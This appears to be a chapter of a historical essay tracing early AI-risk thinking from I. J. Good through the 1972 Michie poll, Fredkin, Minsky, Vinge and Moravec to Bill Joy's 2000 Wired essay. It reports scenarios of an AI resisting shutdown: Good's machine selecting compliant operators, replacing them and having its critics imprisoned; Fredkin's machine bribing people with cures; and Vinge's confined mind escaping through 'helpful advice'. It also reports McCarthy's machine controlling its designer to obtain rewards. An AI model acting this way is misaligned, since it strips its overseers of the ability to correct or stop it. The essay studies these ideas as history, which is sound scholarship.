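Good set out the argument most fully in a paper based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963. According to his note on the paper's dates, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper appeared in the annual *Advances in Computers*, in a volume that some bibliographies date to 1966.

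Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument about what would follow takes up only a few lines, and it helps to spell out the steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
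2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than the people who built it, so it can design a better machine than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can design one that is better still, and this continues for many generations.
5. Machine intelligence therefore grows explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.
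6. People never need to invent anything again, provided that they can keep the machine under control.

Step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is also fairly secure if one accepts the definition. People designed the first machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on their work, unless they succeeded by luck or had already reached a physical limit.

Good's argument depends most on step 4, which he leaves implicit. If each machine designs a successor 50 percent more capable than itself, then after ten generations the latest machine is about 58 times as capable as the first. But if the improvements are 50 percent, then 25 percent, then 12.5 percent, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, yet none ever becomes even two and a half times as capable as the first. Good's argument therefore requires the improvements to stay the same size, or at least not to shrink this fast.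 It also requires each generation to arrive quickly, because people wouldn't call it an explosion if each machine took thirty years to design its successor.

Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which is more confidence than his argument supports. He knew progress might stall. In a note to the 1962 essay, he had considered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise and might become "mentally unbalanced", much as a company or a country can grow too large. He thought there were better explanations for why people aren't cleverer, and he considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He suggested that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

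Good hedged his prediction, writing in his conclusion that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that this showed highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost.

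The first five steps involve no harm to anyone, so they become a warning only if one adds that the machine might pursue something people don't want and that they couldn't stop it. Good brings this in only through the condition in step 6, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because people who don't yet know how to control the machine have to rely on it to tell them truthfully how. They also learn whether it is docile enough only after they have built it.

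The 1965 paper is therefore mainly a case for building the machine, with a condition attached. Good's section on these questions, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", takes up about four of the paper's more than fifty pages. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains, and perhaps machines, store memories and meanings. Good repeated in his conclusion that the machine would be the last invention people need make, but he left out the condition.

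Barrat points out that writers who quote the famous paragraph almost always omit both the opening sentence and the condition. organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* keeps the opening but drops the condition by putting a full stop after "need ever make". Unlike Wilks's cuts, which make Turing sound more worried than he was, this one makes Good sound less worried.

Barrat thinks Good tied survival to the machine because he saw humanity facing more problems than it could solve unaided, such as pollution and the nuclear arms race, and because computers had already helped to save Britain once. Good later described the opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War", which fits Barrat's reading. If Barrat is right, Good was weighing one danger to mankind against another, and in 1965 he was more afraid of what people would do without the machine. "Survival" could refer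 to the people then alive or to the species over the ages. A fear of nuclear war in the next few years makes sense either way, and the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a view about future generations.

### An association for studying the danger

Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which hadn't arrived yet, and repeated his view that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also proposed "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries. But he raised the subject of the ultraintelligent machine mainly because he wanted people to start an association to consider its implications and the safeguards it would need. He hoped they would have discussed both thoroughly by 1980.

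Turing had mentioned the obvious safeguard, switching off the power. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's timeline, Good explains why it might fail. The machine could recommend older men as its operators, because they wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and suggest that they be well paid. Later it could replace them with robots, leaving nobody to turn it off. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed.

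Wiener had also doubted that an off switch was enough, because the operator might not know that anything was wrong. In Good's scenario, the operators could know and still do nothing, because the machine had chosen people with no reason to object. The machine's plan works only if people take its advice about staffing, but they presumably would if its other advice had been excellent. Good doesn't explain why the machine would try to stay on. One possible reason is Samuel's idea of a subsidiary intention, since a machine given any task can't finish it with the power off. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

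He also argued that in 1970 it was not too early to consider the machine, because even if the chance of having it soon was small, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad". Good thought the machine would probably come eventually, so he wasn't asking his readers to prepare for something that would almost certainly never happen.

This is expected-value reasoning. To find the expected value of a possible outcome, one multiplies how good or bad it would be by its probability, so an unlikely event can deserve attention if enough is at stake. Good gave no figures, but it is easy to supply some. About 3.7 billion people were alive in 1970. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that the machine would arrive by 1980 and kill them all:

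0.01 × 3.7 billion = 37 million expected deaths

If an association removed only a thousandth of that risk, it would save 37,000 lives in expectation, and it would require only some meetings and a journal. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation has the same form but includes 100 trillion future lives. Good's conclusion holds without counting those lives, partly because he was asking for so little. If he had wanted governments to give up computers, he would have needed a much higher probability or much more at stake.

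### A world of zombies

In the same paper, Good considered what would be lost if machines took over and people eventually died out. The society of machines might carry on in complex and interesting ways, but if machines can't be conscious, nobody would be left to be interested in it. He called this "a zombie world", and it seemed pointless to him.

He then compared it with human societies in which most people have lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. It seemed to him that such societies had negative utility for as long as they were in that condition. A zombie society would have a utility of zero, so it would be preferable. For example, take a society of 1,000 people and suppose that 950 of them have lives worth −2 each, while the other 50 have lives worth +10:

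(950 × −2) + (50 × 10) = −1,400

Zero is better than that, so on Good's reckoning it would be an improvement if unconscious machines replaced these people.

Good is using something like the impersonal view here, since he ranks the empty world above the miserable one even though nobody would exist to benefit from it. If future people would mostly live well, the same method could easily imply that the stakes are astronomical. Good could have made that argument in 1970, but in this passage he used the method to say that the end of humanity would be better than some of its history. He didn't estimate how many people might live in the future, and his case for the association doesn't depend on comparing the two worlds.

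### Good changes his mind

In 1982, in another passage from Muehlhauser's timeline, Good wrote that philosophers had worked on their problems for 2,500 years and were nowhere near solving them. He asked whether people had to solve these problems before they could design an ethical machine. He thought one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. As in 1965, people would have to trust the machine before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

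His last known comment on the subject is much gloomier. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died, his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, recalled that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and she gave Barrat a copy of the biography.

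In it Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His reason was that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Writing of himself in the third person, he said, "He thinks we are lemmings". He also repeated a line from the 1965 introduction, that man would probably build the machine "in his own image".

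A few unpublished sentences are thin evidence for how Good reasoned, and Barrat, who found them, was pleased that Good had come to share his view. Still, Good wrote them, and he gives a reason based on how countries behave, without mentioning how many people might live in the far future. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to end their countries' rivalry by joining together at a summit, but by 1998 he thought the same kind of rivalry would stop people from keeping the machines under control.

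## How common was such worry among AI researchers before 2000?

Wiener, Turing and Good made their careers outside artificial intelligence, a field that took its name from a workshop John McCarthy held at Dartmouth College in 1956. Few researchers in the field published warnings that people might lose control of the machines, but a 1972 poll suggests that many more thought it could happen.

### The 1972 poll

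Donald Michie directed a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists to a short questionnaire. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered it chose "negligible", most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

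Most respondents expected intelligent machines to enrich human intellectual and cultural life. They also thought there was plenty of time, since their median estimate was that human-level machines were fifty years away (discussed in AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*).

These results don't show how many people skipped the takeover question. Suppose that 40 of the 67 answered it, that 20 of them chose "substantial" or "overwhelming", and that everyone who skipped it thought the risk negligible. Then only about 30 percent of the sample would have seen a serious risk. "Substantial" could also mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Even 30 percent would be a lot for a profession that published so little about the danger.

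### Ten men at Lake Como

Michie had already tried the questionnaire on a smaller group in June 1972, at a conference he organised at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Ten men, nearly all of them computer researchers from universities and large companies, met to discuss the social implications of their work. They worried about losing control of systems too complex to understand, about computers helping "political megalomaniacs", and about "cut-throat competition" between countries. They signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, which committed them to nothing. Michie tried and failed to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976.

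Powell thinks the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate. They had just spent several days speculating, and Michie knew that a report backed by the British government was about to recommend moving money away from research like his. The threat to funding explains Michie's caution better than McCarthy's, as Powell recognises. McCarthy expected AI itself to help people choose good policies, so he saw no need to settle those policies beforehand.

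McCarthy had told Michie in April that human-level intelligence might be five years away or five hundred. Once a machine reached that level, the next generation of computers would make it much more intelligent than people. He thought this would be safe if programmers understood their programs, but he was less sure about systems that improve themselves in ways nobody understands. He said that if a designer trained such a machine by pressing a reward button, it might find controlling the designer easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered the existing attempts too primitive to be dangerous.

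In his memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1973) wrote that people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to. He argued that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in wartime, so the main danger of AI was "its successful use by the bad guys". He thought there was little anyone could or should do yet, because safeguards ought to come from a better understanding of intelligence. By 1976 he was willing to suggest one rule, that nobody should give a poorly understood program operational powers where its actions could cause a disaster.

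The warnings concern people who lose control of a machine by mistake, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who didn't want to go bankrupt. McCarthy was surely right that nobody would want an uncontrollable machine, but that shows only that people wouldn't lose control on purpose. His case for waiting is better, since in 1973 nobody knew what kind of program they would have to make safe. It assumes, however, that whoever first learns how to build such a machine will also take the time to work out the safeguards.

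### Fredkin and Minsky

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was much more alarmed than McCarthy. He told Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, that machines would eventually have goals of their own whatever people did. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it was a million times smarter than its owner. He also thought machines might make progress in hours that had taken human societies tens of thousands of years, so a single laboratory could suddenly have immense power. He gave the example of Stanford's AI laboratory taking over the world.

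Fredkin also rejected McCarthy's idea of asking an intelligent machine what to do about intelligent machines, because it assumes that the good guys get one first. He thought switching the machine off wouldn't work either, since it could keep people from wanting to, perhaps by occasionally offering them a cure for a disease.

Fredkin nevertheless opposed stopping the research. Computers were becoming so cheap that a child working alone might one day develop AI, and he thought preventing this would require making the use of electricity a capital offence everywhere. If a mad scientist built a machine in the mountains of Ecuador, he thought, people would need another AI to find out. He concluded that researchers should develop AI in the way best for all of society. He wanted to make the future "more secure for human beings", and he thought the dangers he described could arrive within the lifetimes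 of people he knew.

Fredkin told McCorduck, "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way." His colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some told him to wait until it was more obvious that intelligent machines were coming, but he thought that would be too late. He said one common attitude was that he was right, but that saying so would do the world a great disservice.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said that some people should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. McCorduck quotes him saying this in reply to people who thought researchers should solve poverty and famine instead of working on AI. He added that anyone who didn't prepare might turn out, decades later, to have been the only person who could have helped. His argument about priorities resembles those effective altruists later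 made, but he was thinking decades ahead and asking only a certain number of people to worry.

Minsky (1984), in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. Instead, they would tell a computer what they wanted, and other programs would work out how to do it. Citing "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener had, he warned that the more freedom people leave to any servant, the more likely they are to discover too late that it misunderstood their goals.

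Minsky then added a difficulty that Wiener hadn't considered. He thought that nobody has a single, pure set of wishes, and that people deceive themselves when they believe they know exactly what they want and just can't express it clearly. A factory owner may want high profits, loyal workers and a bigger factory than his brother's, without having decided how much of one he would give up for another. Wiener had advised people to make sure that the purpose in the machine is the one they really desire, but if Minsky is right, they may have no settled purpose to compare it with.

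He wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs that make themselves increasingly powerful. People would be tempted to do this partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. "The slightest accident of careless design" could then lead such programs to put their goals ahead of ours.

Minsky didn't say in these passages why that would be bad, or whether it would be worse because of the people who would never be born. He also didn't always sound worried. In a 1994 *Scientific American* article, he asked whether robots would inherit the earth and answered that they would, but that they would be our children.

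### Faster than people can follow

Ray Solomonoff, who had been at the Dartmouth workshop, was more concerned with the pace of change. In a 1985 paper on the time scale of AI, he imagined people having to absorb in one year the kind of scientific and technical upheaval that had previously taken a century. The mathematician Jack Schwartz also speculated in the 1980s that the changes might overwhelm humanity. A society could be overwhelmed in this way even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

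Vinge was a mathematician and novelist, so he counts as an AI researcher only loosely. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had grasped how machine intelligence would run away but hadn't pursued the most disturbing consequences, and he argued that a machine like Good's would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

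The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use such machines safely by confining them, physically or with rules, and examining their results. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoners' own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

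A year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year in about half a minute. In about five minutes, it could spend the equivalent of ten years planning its next sentence.

A confined machine can escape only if its keepers act on its advice. If they accepted only answers they could check, such as mathematical proofs, it would have much less chance to trick them, but it would also be less useful. Vinge made the same objection to Drexler's other safeguard. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it clearly inferior to one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. I. J. Good came to a similar view of international competition in 1998.

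This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a confined machine outwitting its keepers. Even if one laboratory confined its machine perfectly, the danger would come from someone else's. For the same reason, Vinge thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He recommended more work on computer networks and on interfaces that let people and computers think together, so that people might become the superhuman intelligence themselves.

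Vinge considered human extinction possible but wrote that it "may not be the scariest possibility". He drew a comparison with the ways people treat animals, and imagined machines keeping minds about as capable as ours for narrow tasks such as signal processing. He feared what might happen to minds that exist, and didn't try to count the lives that extinction would prevent. He admitted that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

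### Decisions that machines shouldn't make

Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT computer scientist, is probably the best-known critic of AI from within the field before 2000. But he made a different objection, arguing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can, such as taking over the work of a judge or a psychotherapist. He thought these roles require respect and understanding that only another human can offer.

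In a magazine survey of fears about computers, *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) mentioned the worry that people would give up their duty to make moral and social decisions. He thought this would no longer matter if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be better too. Weizenbaum would have objected even then. Wiener and Vinge would have little to fear from a court machine that always obeyed, never made a mistake, and sentenced offenders more fairly than any judge, but Weizenbaum would still want a human judge.

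The two kinds of objection share one worry. A 1984 column, *Good Data Going Bad*, describes a televised debate between Michie and Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum thought that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension. Wiener and the group at Lake Como had the same worry, and Michie had circulated an earlier paper of Weizenbaum's there. But after the book came out, Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy", and other prominent researchers wrote reviews defending their discipline.

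Weizenbaum called those researchers "the artificial intelligentsia" and condemned them for not asking what their work would do to people. Powell argues that historians have drawn too much from this quarrel and made Weizenbaum look like the field's only dissenter. The Lake Como meeting took place four years before Weizenbaum's book. Simply counting critics of AI would also be misleading, since his main argument has no bearing on whether machines will escape control.

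### Moravec's case for hurrying

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to displace people and largely welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he treated them as humanity's descendants. His writing later alarmed Bill Joy. Moravec did see a danger. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", and that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. But he thought we had "very little choice" about rushing ahead if our culture was to remain viable.

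Moravec's reason was that something will eventually destroy any culture that stands still, whether an unstoppable virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun. A bigger and more competent culture can survive bigger disasters, which happen less often. He argued that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever", meaning a chance greater than zero.

The mathematics is sound. If a culture has a 10 percent chance of perishing every century, its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and it will almost certainly perish eventually. If it grows so quickly that the risk halves each century, its chance of surviving forever is

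0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Moravec used this long-run reasoning to argue against caution, fifteen years before Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. He valued the survival of a culture and didn't multiply its value by the number of future lives. Apparently he didn't much care whether people or machines carried the culture on.

However, the argument is a poor reason to hurry. Suppose that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending our culture in any given century. Waiting a century to build the machines more carefully then exposes us to that risk. If the extra care removes a 1 in 100 chance that the machines destroy everything we value, waiting removes a hundred times more risk than it adds. Someone who wants our culture to last forever should usually accept the delay.

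Moravec could reply that being replaced by machines isn't a disaster if they continue our culture. That might persuade someone who shares his values, if the machines don't create Good's zombie world, in which nobody is left to be interested in anything. It would not reassure Fredkin, who was trying to protect human beings.

The table compares what these writers feared and what they wanted people to do. Its third column gives the moral concern behind each position, though several writers left theirs largely unstated.

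| | Harm feared | Moral concern | Action urged |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1972–76 | The wrong side wins a conflict by using AI | Mostly unstated | Do more research, and set policy later |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | People hand over decisions that need human judgment | Respect for people, and responsibility | Keep machines out of some roles |
| Fredkin, 1979 | Machines pursue their own goals, or one group gains immense power | Security of human beings | Develop AI for the good of all society |
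| Minsky, 1979–84 | Machines misread our goals or put their own first | Mostly unstated | Have some people study the danger |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Change comes too fast to absorb | Disruption of society | Think ahead about the effects |
| Moravec, 1988 | A natural disaster ends our culture | Survival of the culture, perhaps forever | Build the machines quickly |
| Vinge, 1993 | Extinction, or life at the mercy of machines | What happens to human beings | Enhance human intelligence |

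### What silence can show

In 2020 a user of the forum LessWrong asked why nobody in the 1950s had written a book like *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI. The question, titled *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, included three possible explanations. The pioneers might have published warnings that the user hadn't come across. They might have known privately that powerful AI was a long way off. Or the risks might be so counter-intuitive that people needed another sixty years to understand them.

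One commenter suggested that warnings made up about the same share of writing on AI as they do now, and that there was simply a thousand times less writing overall, but gave no count to support this. Another linked to Muehlhauser's timeline, which supports the first explanation up to a point. The 1972 poll supports the second, since half the respondents thought human-level machines were at least fifty years away. The third looks weak, because Good saw in 1959 that machines would need the right aims, and McCarthy explained in only a sentence or two in 1972 how a machine might control its designer to get a reward.

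The timeline can't show how common such worries were, because it collects new ideas about catastrophic risk and leaves out everyone who had none. Three of its thirteen dated entries are by Good, and another four begin with a play or a work of fiction. Moravec is arguably the only author listed who made a career in AI. A commenter complained in 2012 that the set was "cherry picked" and ignored the many qualified people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked for an example from before 1993, and the commenter replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular.

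Some researchers rejected such worry. Samuel attacked Wiener's warning in 1960, and McCarthy argued in 1973 that people could keep AI under control. About half of those who answered Michie's question thought the risk of a takeover was negligible. But sceptics wrote even less about the subject than worried researchers did, so any collection of texts makes the field look more worried than it was.

Researchers did write about other effects of their work. According to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), the field's main international conference that year held three sessions on funding, applications and impact. In *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) presented a survey of experts there, which Powell describes as strongly optimistic. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*,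 Rosenberg (1988) discussed how people might misuse expert systems, image processing, robots and language programs as these spread into workplaces and shops.

Other researchers were selling the technology. The Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum had co-founded two AI companies, and The New York Review of Books mocked a book he wrote with McCorduck for scolding American intellectuals who hadn't joined their revolution. Researchers looking for investors or grants had an obvious reason not to mention that machines might take over.

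Silence also meant different things at different times. Good (1962) recalled that around 1950 most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, so they had nothing to warn about. By the 1970s, AI researchers generally thought it was feasible, and some of those who stayed silent may have agreed with Fredkin that it was dangerous.

The less likely a worried researcher was to speak up, the less we can infer from silence. Suppose we start by giving a certain researcher in 1975 a 50 percent chance of having been worried. If only 5 percent of worried researchers ever published a warning, finding none from this one lowers that chance to about 49 percent. If 80 percent published one, it lowers the chance to about 17 percent. Fredkin's account of his colleagues suggests that the share who published was low, though he was complaining about them at the time and may have exaggerated.

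We can't infer the motives of researchers who didn't state them. People who thought a takeover was a substantial risk in 1972 may have been afraid for their children, troubled by the loss of humanity's future, or looking forward to the takeover, as Moravec did. Michie's questionnaire, which didn't cover motives, is good evidence that dozens of computer scientists had considered the danger long before effective altruism existed, but it isn't evidence of their moral reasons for caring about it.

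## What did Bill Joy argue in 2000, and where did his argument come from?

Unlike most of those researchers, Bill Joy explained at length why he was worried. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and as a graduate student he had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that three new technologies could drive humanity to extinction, and that people should stop developing the parts that are too dangerous.

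The three were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. AI was only one of his worries, and not always the chief one. In a short early version of the essay, given as a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, he put AI last of the three and thought people might well create it "within the next century".

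### Copying, and who can do it

Joy had designed microprocessors, and until 1999 he expected Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in chip performance, to run out in about 2010. Then a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and he began to expect another thirty years of growth. If performance doubles every 18 months, it doubles 20 times in thirty years, which multiplies it by about a million. In his 2000 essay, Joy concluded that by 2030 people could mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought this would make an intelligent robot possible.

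The weak step in Joy's argument is from computing power to intelligence. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that faster chips won't necessarily be smarter, in a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable and knew how bad it was. But this made him more worried, because it suggested that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

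Joy argued that the products of all three technologies could copy themselves. A bomb goes off only once, but a single microscopic machine could become about a billion in thirty days if its numbers doubled daily and nothing stopped it. Joy feared that someone would engineer a "white plague", a phrase from a Frank Herbert novel in which a grieving biologist releases a disease that kills selectively. He also feared that nanotechnology would produce "gray goo", tiny replicators that spread like pollen and destroy all other life. He thought an intelligent robot that could build evolved copies of itself would start a new species, which might replace ours.

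He also thought small groups, or even individuals, could cause such disasters. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but the new technologies might require only knowledge. Wider access raises the risk even if each person with access is very unlikely to do harm. Suppose each government or laboratory able to start a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If eight governments have the ability, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 0.8 percent. If a thousand laboratories have it, the chance is about 63 percent. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that went disastrously wrong.

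Robots fit this scheme less well than germs do. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be dangerous even if only one ever existed, and building the first might take a large company. Joy also said little about how a machine could end up with the wrong purpose, which had been Wiener's main concern. He relied on other writers for his account of the dangers particular to intelligent machines.

### Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec

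Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always regarded such ideas as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he predicted that people would gain near immortality through robotics. Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers.

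A long quotation in the book troubled him most. It starts from the assumption that machines can do everything better than people, and describes how people could lose control without the machines revolting. As society grows more complex, people leave more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually nobody can make the decisions that keep society running, and people can't switch the machines off because that "would amount to suicide". Alternatively, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might exterminate everyone else or use propaganda to reduce the birth rate. A kinder elite might look after people so thoroughly that they become like domestic animals.

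Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. One of his bombs badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning". The first half of that reasoning resembles the weaker version of Wiener's slave paradox, in which the Roman follows his slave's advice because he can't judge it. It doesn't require machines that are hostile or can even copy themselves. Kaczynski's moral objection was that people would lose their freedom, which he thought would be bad even if they were happy.

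Joy found a different account of how machines might displace people in Hans Moravec's newer book, *Robot*. Moravec had argued in 1988 for building intelligent machines quickly. He thought robots in a completely free market would do to people what northern mammals did to South America's marsupials. Those mammals moved south when the isthmus of Panama rose out of the sea, and they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec added that governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots to support people.

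For nanotechnology, Joy went back to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he had enjoyed in the 1980s. He was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

Joy took his figure for the overall risk from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more. He doesn't say over what period. A 30 percent risk over five centuries, for example, is only about 7 percent per century. Kurzweil, who admitted that people always accused him of optimism, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

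In a note, Joy adds that Leslie's estimate goes up if one accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Carter reasoned that we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest of all the humans who will ever live, which is some reason to expect that humanity won't last many more centuries. The argument uses enormous numbers of future people only to estimate how likely extinction is, not how bad it would be.

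Most of these writers were transhumanists or close to them. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Kaczynski, who wanted to get rid of modern technology, is the exception. Joy doesn't mention Wiener, Turing or Good. He quotes *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history by George Dyson that takes its title from Samuel Butler's letter, but only for Dyson's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines.

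### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Joy considered two other solutions before proposing his own. Drexler had suggested protecting the living world from dangerous replicators with a shield of tiny machines that would work like an immune system. Joy thought the shield would be extremely dangerous, because it could attack the living world just as an immune system can attack the body it protects. He also told Walker that such a defence would have to be perfect, since a single virus that got through could spread.

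The other solution was to colonise space before disaster struck. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be most of us, and he suspected that we would take our problems with us. Suppose a ship saves 10,000 people while 6 billion die on Earth. If we count only people already alive, the ship prevents less than two millionths of the loss. If we also count future lives, and the colony flourishes, it prevents nearly all of the loss. Joy's objection makes sense only if the people left behind matter a great deal in their own right.

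The only option Joy saw left was relinquishment, which meant giving up technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. A treaty against biological weapons followed in 1972, and one against chemical weapons in 1993. He explained the American decision as self-interest. Biological weapons take enormous effort to invent, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody invented them.

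This reasoning could apply to a dangerous AI program, since software is even easier to copy than a germ. But a country that gives up germ weapons doesn't lose anything it could have sold. Joy admitted that the new technologies don't divide clearly into military and commercial uses, which makes it hard to tell forbidden research from legitimate research. He expected that inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

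Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* that the London-based Institute for Social Invention had already proposed such an oath.

Joy never specified which research on intelligent machines people should abandon. He went on working to make software more reliable, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the work made the world more dangerous.

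### Joy's moral reasons

Joy's simplest reason was self-preservation. He asked whether we need to take "such a high risk of total destruction" to gain more knowledge and possessions.

He also believed that technologists are responsible for what they make, and his example was the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues built it because they feared Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, they had calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world. Edward Teller, who first raised the possibility, said he was later able to rule it out. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and one could object to the test without counting anyone unborn. Joy thought the project had continued mainly through momentum, and he feared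 his own profession would behave the same way.

Joy's argument for humility came partly from his grandmother, who had been a nurse for almost 70 years and objected to the overuse of antibiotics. He thought she would find it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making relatively simple things work. He turned to the Dalai Lama for a new ethical basis. The Dalai Lama taught that people should live with love and compassion and that societies need a stronger sense of universal responsibility. Joy found this ethic more attractive than Kurzweil's dream of near immortality.

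None of these reasons depends on how many people might live in the future, but Joy was concerned with humanity as a whole as well as with individual deaths. He wrote about the fate of "our species" and called gray goo a depressing end to "our human adventure on Earth". In his 1999 talk, he said that intelligent life is probably rare in the universe, that its rarity alone should make us treat it as precious, and that we "must think for the long term". Its rarity would be a reason to regret the end of humanity even in Parfit's example, in which everyone lives for a thousand years and nobody has children. This argument is the closest Joy comes to longtermism, but he doesn't suggest that the loss would be greater if more people would otherwise have lived, and he left the point about rarity out of the essay.

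One of the friends Joy consulted, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, did think about the very distant future. He had started a foundation to build a clock that would run for 10,000 years. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask him about Kurzweil's predictions, and Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

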